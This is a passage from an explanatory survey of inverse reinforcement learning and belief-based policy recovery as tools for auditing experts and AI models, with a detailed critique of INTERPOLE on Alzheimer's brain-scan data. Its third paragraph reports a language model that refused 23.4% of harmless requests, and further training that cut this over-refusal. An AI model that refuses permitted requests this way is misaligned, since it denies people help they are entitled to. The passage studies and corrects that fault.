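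The test is also weak if the true reward barely changed the model. In the larger of the two models that Joselowitz and colleagues audited, the true reward lowered the rate of toxic outputs from 23.7% to 22.2%, and the recovered reward lowered it to 22.3%. The smaller model is more informative because its rate fell further, from 12.4% to 6.7% with the true reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one.

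Retraining can expose errors that accuracy figures don't show, because it pushes the model towards outputs that neither version had produced before. Bou and colleagues found that a reward fitted in a single round picked the trained model's output about as often as one fitted in five rounds (76% and 75%). But when they retrained a model on the first round's reward, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, the outputs were fluent and about as non-toxic as with the true reward.

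An auditor can also act on the explanation and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Beigi and colleagues had a model that refused 23.4% of harmless requests. They trained it further with a penalty on the features they had linked to excessive caution. It then refused 8.2% of harmless requests, while its refusal rate for harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. If the features had merely accompanied the refusals, penalising them should not have reduced refusals of harmless requests alone. This is better evidence for the explanation than a high correlation, though it covers only one kind of fault in one model.

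Predicting behaviour in new settings is the hardest test of a recovered reward, and it is what an auditor most needs. Even a correct reward may not be enough to make such predictions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an AI system would do outside the setting where it learned. They assume that the analyst knows what the system is trying to maximise, and that the system correctly predicts the effect of each of its actions in the original setting.

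In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In ordinary patients, treatment 0 works 40% of the time and treatment 1 works 60% of the time. The AI then has to treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models of the disease that fit everything the AI has seen equally well. In the first, treatment 0 would work in 20% of the new patients and treatment 1 in 80%. In the second, treatment 0 would work in 80% and treatment 1 in 40%. An AI that has learned the first model would therefore choose treatment 1, and one that has learned the second would choose treatment 0, even though nothing in their past behaviour distinguishes them.

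The data do limit what the AI can believe. Two fifths of the ordinary patients already had that blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for all of them. Nobody knows how the other three fifths would respond at that level, so the AI could expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients. For treatment 0, the range is 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the analyst can't rule out either choice.

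If 90% of the ordinary patients had already had that blood pressure, the ranges would be much narrower. Suppose that, counting only successes in patients with that blood pressure, treatment 1 had worked in 80% of all patients and treatment 0 in 30%. The AI's estimated success rate would then have to be between 80% and 90% for treatment 1 and between 30% and 40% for treatment 0, so the analyst could predict the AI's choice with confidence.

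## Is a reward a better explanation than a map from beliefs to actions?

To predict an action from a reward, an analyst has to work out the expert's belief and then the best plan for it. A more direct approach leaves out the reward and describes what the expert tends to do at each belief. Hüyük and colleagues argue that this is the better explanation of individual decisions, because a reward applies to a whole task and does little to explain why a doctor ordered a particular scan. Their method, INTERPOLE, did well in the simulated clinics described in earlier sections.

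### Regions of belief

INTERPOLE combines a belief update with a rule for choosing actions. The update follows the usual formula, but uses the T, O and b₀ that the expert believes, which may differ from the true ones. The expert can therefore misjudge how often a test gives the wrong result, but is assumed to apply Bayes' theorem correctly.

The rule gives each action a "mean vector" μ_a, which is a point in the space of beliefs:

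P(a | b) = exp(−β‖b − μ_a‖²) / Σ_a′ exp(−β‖b − μ_a′‖²)

The expert is more likely to take an action the closer the belief is to that action's point. The number β (η in the paper's notation) sets how sharply the expert switches between actions.

With three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The boundary between two actions is the line halfway between their points. Suppose a patient is normal, mildly impaired or demented, and β is 1. The point for "scan" is the mild impairment corner, and the point for "no scan" is the normal corner. If a doctor believes there is an 80% chance that the patient is mildly impaired and a 20% chance that the patient is normal, that belief is at a squared distance of 0.08 from the "scan" point and 1.28 from the "no scan" point. The probability of a scan is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 0.77.

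Such boundaries can make vague guidelines precise. A guideline may tell doctors to order a second test if the risk of disease is "significant". If the fitted points for testing and for stopping are at risks of 0.5 and 0.1, doctors in practice treat a risk above the midpoint, 0.3, as significant.

The map is closer to a reward than it looks. When the squared distance is multiplied out, the term ‖b‖² is the same for every action and cancels, which leaves

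P(a | b) ∝ exp(β Σ_s b(s) R(s, a)), with R(s, a) = 2μ_a(s) − ‖μ_a‖²

This is the softmax rule for an expert who looks one step ahead, so every INTERPOLE map matches the behaviour of some such expert. In the example, a scan has a reward of 1 if the patient is mildly impaired and −1 otherwise. But this reward combines the cost of the scan with the value of what it may reveal. A full POMDP solution separates the two.

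Using one mean vector per action also limits the map, because each action gets a single region without gaps. Suppose a doctor can send a patient home, prescribe a pill or operate, depending on how likely the disease is. A weak test is worth ordering near the borders between home and pill and between pill and surgery, but not in between, where no single result would change the decision. A planner can produce these two separate regions for "test", which a single mean vector can't represent.

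### Fitting the map

The analyst supplies the demonstrations and the list of hidden states. The algorithm looks for the most probable values of T, O, b₀, β and the mean vectors, given the data and a prior. It is a form of expectation-maximisation:

1. Start from a guess at all the parameters.
2. Use the whole record to compute how probable each hidden state and each transition was at each step. As in Makino and Takeuchi's sampler, the expert's choices add nothing here.
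3. Change the parameters a little in the direction that makes the record more probable. For the transition and observation probabilities, this direction has two parts. One comes from the expected counts of events, as in Baum–Welch, and the other from how a change would shift the expert's later beliefs and so the probabilities of the recorded actions.
4. Repeat until no further improvement is possible.

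The result is a single estimate, not a posterior, so the analyst can't tell how far a boundary could move and still fit the data.

### The cost of a gradient

Step 3 needs the derivative of each action's log-probability with respect to each unknown parameter θ_i. If a reward took the place of the mean vectors and β were 1, this derivative would be

D(b, a) − Σ_a′ P(a′ | b) D(b, a′)

where D is the derivative of the Q-value. D satisfies an equation much like the one for Q-values:

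D(b, a) = ρ(b, a) + γ Σ_z P(z | b, a) Σ_a′ P(a′ | b′) D(b′, a′)

Here ρ collects the immediate effects of θ_i on the reward and on the next belief. Computing D at one belief requires D at every belief that could follow, as well as the expert's Q-values, which come from solving the POMDP. This is why Hüyük and colleagues conclude that computing a single gradient is at least as hard as solving the POMDP.

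Their example of a ρ that is not convex in the belief, and so cannot be handled by the usual solvers, has an error. The example has two states, one action and an unknown probability p that the state stays the same. The calculation includes the effect of p on the probability of each observation but omits its effect on the belief that follows. With both effects included, ρ is (2b − 1)/2, where b is the probability of one of the states. This is linear in b, and therefore convex. They are still right that ρ need not be convex, because using 1 − p as the parameter reverses the sign of ρ. Any ρ that curves upwards then curves downwards, and ρ is usually curved when the expert has a real choice.

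With mean vectors, no planning is necessary. Each belief follows from the last by a simple formula, so a record resembles a neural network with one layer per step, and the computer can pass derivatives back through it. The work grows in proportion to

n τ² S² × max(S, AZ)

for n records of τ steps, with S states, A actions and Z observations. For the Alzheimer's data below, this comes to about three million operations for each gradient.

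The proof is about exact gradients. A sampler needs Q-values but no gradients, and inverse rational control plans in advance, although both usually rely on approximate solutions. The proof is a good reason to expect reward inference to be slow, but it doesn't show that a reward, once found, is a worse explanation.

### Doctors ordering brain scans

Hüyük and colleagues applied INTERPOLE to data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which followed patients through visits six months apart. The hidden state is normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. At each visit, the doctor decides whether to order an MRI scan, which shows whether the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, is smaller than average, average or larger. Each visit also includes a cognitive test with three possible results. Counting "no scan" as a fourth MRI result, there are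 12 possible combinations of MRI and test results.

The main text gives the number of patients as 1,737. According to the appendix, 1,626 remained after visits without a cognitive score and visits after a gap were removed. Most had three consecutive visits.

The table shows how well each method predicted whether the doctor would order a scan. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Higher is better for the two "area" measures, and random ranking would give 0.5 for the first. The reported spreads around these averages run from 0.01 to 0.11, so small differences between methods mean little.

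| Method | Brier score | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Two-stage, without a reward | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Two-stage, with a reward | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Joint, with a reward | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

INTERPOLE did about as well as the neural network, so it lost little accuracy by having a simple form. But no method predicted the scans well. Random ranking has a precision-recall score about equal to the share of visits with a scan. The two-stage method with a reward ranked visits almost at random and scored 0.78, which suggests that doctors ordered scans at roughly 78% of visits. Predicting a 78% chance of a scan at every visit would give a Brier score of 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.17, the same as INTERPOLE's.

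The comparison is not strong evidence against rewards either. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, close to the results of both reward-based methods. Such scores would be expected if the methods' samplers had barely moved from starting rewards near zero, as their settings suggest.

Other methods have since predicted these decisions better. In *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023) use a logistic regression whose weights a neural network recalculates from the patient's history at each visit. It scored 0.72 on the ROC measure, and an ordinary logistic regression scored 0.66. They did not run INTERPOLE themselves but cite two earlier scores for it, the original 0.60 and a 0.44 from a later group. Their own recurrent network scored 0.72, while the one in the table scored 0.61, so the set-ups probably differed. Even so, a simple regression may predict these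 doctors' decisions at least as well as a model of their beliefs does.

### Late diagnoses and unnecessary scans

INTERPOLE was designed for auditing decisions, and Hüyük and colleagues used it to look for two kinds of problem, one of which is belated diagnosis. They call a diagnosis belated if the doctor skipped a scan at a visit where the fitted map gave a scan a probability above one half, and a later scan raised the estimated belief in one state to at least 90%. This applied to 6.5% of patients. One of them had no scan at the first two visits, and the scan at the third made impairment almost certain, which the doctor could apparently have known a year earlier.

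They call a scan uninformative if it barely changed the estimated belief and no other result would have changed it much either. About 19% of scans met this definition. The second condition matters because a scan can be worth ordering even if it confirms what the doctor already thought. For one patient, the last scan barely changed the belief, but a different result would have moved it sharply towards mild impairment.

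| Patients | Belated diagnoses | Uninformative scans |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5% | 18.8% |
| Over 75 | 9.3% | 18.1% |
| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 8.8% | 19.3% |
| With signs of impairment from the first visit | 9.3% | 26.1% |
| Women | 7.2% | 17.6% |
| Men | 6.0% | 19.8% |

These figures are better suited to choosing cases for review than to judging doctors. "Belated" means later than the same group of doctors usually made the diagnosis, and nobody checked the cases against an independent diagnosis. A scan counts as uninformative if the change in belief is more than half a standard deviation below the average. If the changes followed a bell curve, 31% of scans would be labeled uninformative however useful they were. The breakdowns by sex are also inconsistent, since the rates in the table imply that about half of the patients with belated diagnoses were women, while a separate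 summary of those patients gives 39%.

A clinician who took part in the survey described below raised a more basic objection. International guidelines recommend the MRI mainly to rule out other causes of impairment, such as those needing surgery, and a review of the evidence had found it too inaccurate to diagnose dementia early. In this clinician's view, the worsening cognitive score had revealed the example patient's condition, and the doctor had probably ordered the scan to rule out other causes. The model has no state for other causes, so it could represent the scan only as a way to tell normality, impairment and dementia apart. A reward defined on the same three states would have the same problem. ADNI is also a research study, so some scans may have followed a study schedule rather than a doctor's judgement.

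### What clinicians preferred

Hüyük and colleagues surveyed nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China. After a short presentation on rewards and beliefs, the clinicians answered two questions. They did not know which method the researchers had proposed.

One question showed nine clinicians a patient's history in three forms: the latest action and observation, the full list of actions and observations, and a path of beliefs across the triangle. All nine chose the path. The other question showed them the doctors' policy as a table of rewards and as a triangle with a decision boundary. Seven chose the boundary and two chose the rewards.

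The vote for belief paths is clear, even in so small a group. The vote against rewards is weaker evidence, because nine people with no preference would split at least 7 to 2 in favour of the boundary about 9% of the time. The format may have mattered as much as the content. One clinician commented, "I always prefer pictures to tables". Another liked the triangle but found its scale hard to interpret, and thought doctors were more used to the table.

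The wording of the questions also favoured the map. Each question stated a hypothesis and asked which form expressed it most readily. The hypothesis about policies concerned how likely a doctor was to order a scan, which is what a decision boundary shows. Nobody asked the clinicians why a doctor would want the scan, or what the doctor would do if scans became cheaper. The survey measured the clinicians' preferences, not whether they drew correct conclusions, and the researchers who ran it had designed one of the two methods.

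A later survey has a similar limitation. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) describes policies as decision trees that branch directly on the patient's measurements, without beliefs over hidden states, and points out that many clinical guidelines already take this form. Five British clinicians rated the trees easier to understand than INTERPOLE's boundaries. Pace and colleagues, who had designed the trees, acknowledge that a firm conclusion would need more participants. Their survey also didn't test rewards as explanations.

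### When a test becomes cheaper

The strongest argument for a reward is that it can predict behaviour under new conditions. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a disease, and a test is right 80% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. The doctor repeats the test until there are two more positive results than negative ones, or two more negative than positive, and then makes a diagnosis. The doctor is 80% sure when the difference is one and 94% sure when it is two. An analyst who fits a map from beliefs to actions would put the boundary between testing and diagnosing somewhere between 80% and 94%.

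An analyst who fits a reward would ask what penalty for a wrong diagnosis makes this rule optimal. The penalty in the table is in units of the price of one test.

| Lead before diagnosing | Confidence | Average number of tests | Penalties for which this rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 | 3 to 14 |
| 2 | 94% | 2.9 | 14 to 44 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 | 44 to 154 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 | 154 to 584 |

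The doctor's penalty must be between 14 and 44 times the price of a test. If that price falls by three quarters, the same penalty is worth between 55 and 175 tests, so the doctor should wait for a lead of three, or perhaps four. The analyst can predict this without knowing the exact penalty. But the map's boundary remains below 94%, so it predicts that the doctor will still stop at a lead of two.

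The reward also helps to explain why the doctor stops at 94%. A second doctor with the same habits might work in a clinic where the test costs ten times as much. Their maps would be identical, but the second doctor must consider a wrong diagnosis about ten times as bad in money terms, give or take the width of the range. An auditor who wanted the first doctor to be more careful could try making tests cheaper, which the map gives no reason to consider.

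Within a single setting, a reward is little simpler than a map, although it is often described as the simpler explanation. With S states and A actions, a full reward table has S × A numbers, and a map has A × (S − 1) plus β. A reward is simpler when the same one applies in several settings. Ten clinics with ten different prices could need ten maps, but one reward would cover them all if the doctors had the same priorities.

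A map based on beliefs can adapt to some changes. If a new test is right 95% of the time, and the doctor knows this, a single result makes the doctor 95% sure. That is past the boundary, so the map predicts one test per patient. A penalty below about 26 leads to the same prediction, while a higher one means the doctor should wait for a lead of two. A rule copied from the records that uses only test results, such as "wait for a lead of two", would not adapt to the new test.

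The prediction from the reward depends on the doctor noticing the new price, caring about it and working out a new plan. A doctor who follows a written protocol would still stop at a lead of two, as the map predicts. Hüyük and colleagues measured accuracy on patients from the same study, so their results don't show which prediction would be right for real doctors.

Ambiguity in the reward can also lead to wrong predictions. An earlier section described a shaped version of the tiger reward that gives the same behaviour as the original. Its adjustment for opening a door assumes that the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door afterwards. If the tiger instead always moved to the left after a door was opened, the shaped reward would undervalue opening a door by 1.5. Changing the penalty for listening would not cause this error, because the adjustment does not depend on that penalty.

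An analyst can use both explanations by first fitting a map from beliefs to actions, which gives an estimate of the expert's beliefs without assuming that the expert plans well. The analyst can then ask which rewards, if any, would lead a good planner with those beliefs to switch actions at the same boundaries.

### Fixing the reward and inferring the mistakes

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) proposes a framework that includes both approaches. A planner turns a set of parameters into behaviour, and an inverse planner infers parameters from behaviour. The analyst decides which parameters to fix and which to infer. Inferring only the reward gives ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If the parameters are a belief update and a set of decision regions, the result is INTERPOLE. Running the planner on the inferred parameters produces the closest match to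 the real behaviour that this type of explanation allows, so the analyst can check how much the explanation misses.

The framework also allows the analyst to fix the reward as a standard and infer how the expert departs from it. Jarrett and colleagues argue that this is often the more useful question in medicine, because an investigator can usually state the costs and benefits of a right or wrong diagnosis. Their example describes an imperfect expert with three parameters:

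- **Flexibility** is how readily the expert departs from a default choice, such as a guideline. The probability of an action is proportional to P₀(a) exp(Q(b, a)/α), where P₀ is the default and 1/α is the flexibility.
- **Optimism** is how far the expert favours models of the world in which things turn out well. The weight of each model is its neutral probability times exp(K/κ), where K is the value the expert could expect if that model were true. The optimism is 1/κ, and a negative κ describes a pessimist.
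- **Adaptivity** is how willing the expert is to let beliefs change. An expert with low adaptivity treats surprising changes of belief as a cost.

Suppose a doctor considers two models of a test equally likely, and expects a value of 1 under the first and 2 under the second. The doctor gives the second model a weight of 0.73 if κ is 1, and almost exactly 0.5 if κ is 1,000.

Jarrett and colleagues tried this in a simulated clinic where the reward is −1 for each test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and −36 for a wrong one. The test is right 70% of the time. An unbiased doctor would declare a patient diseased after three positive results in a row, but two biased doctors did so after only two results. One was too optimistic about the test, and the other evaluated the evidence correctly but had low adaptivity. From 1,000 simulated patients per doctor, the method correctly distinguished the two biases.

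Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning inferred that the optimistic doctor considered a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as important as a right one, and the unadaptive doctor 2.6 times, with uncertainties of about 0.3. The true figure for both was 3.6. An auditor who relied on the inferred rewards would conclude that both doctors cared too little about mistakes, although neither had unusual goals and one needed better information about the test.

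This success depended on the method being given the true reward. If an analyst also had to infer the reward, a smaller penalty for mistakes would be a third possible explanation for the early diagnoses, and the analyst might not be able to rule it out. The simulated doctors also had exactly the kinds of bias that the method is designed to detect.

For the ADNI patients, Jarrett and colleagues had to choose the reward themselves. They set a penalty of 1 for each scan and a reward of 2.5 once the doctor was more than 90% sure of the patient's state. This rewards the doctor for being certain, not directly for the patient's health, and other choices could lead to different conclusions about the doctors' biases. The model had a slightly better Brier score than INTERPOLE (0.16 versus 0.17) but a slightly worse precision-recall score (0.77 versus 0.81).

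The estimated κ was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for patients with the ApoE4 risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. Jarrett and colleagues interpret this as less optimism about patients at higher risk, with optimism falling from each group to the next. At a κ of 3.86, a model of the world that is better by 1 gets 30% more weight, compared with 0.2% more at 602 and 0.04% more at 2,265. The difference between the overall figure and the risk groups is therefore large, but the differences among the three risk groups are too small to affect any decision, so they are no evidence that doctors are more cautious about older patients than about women.
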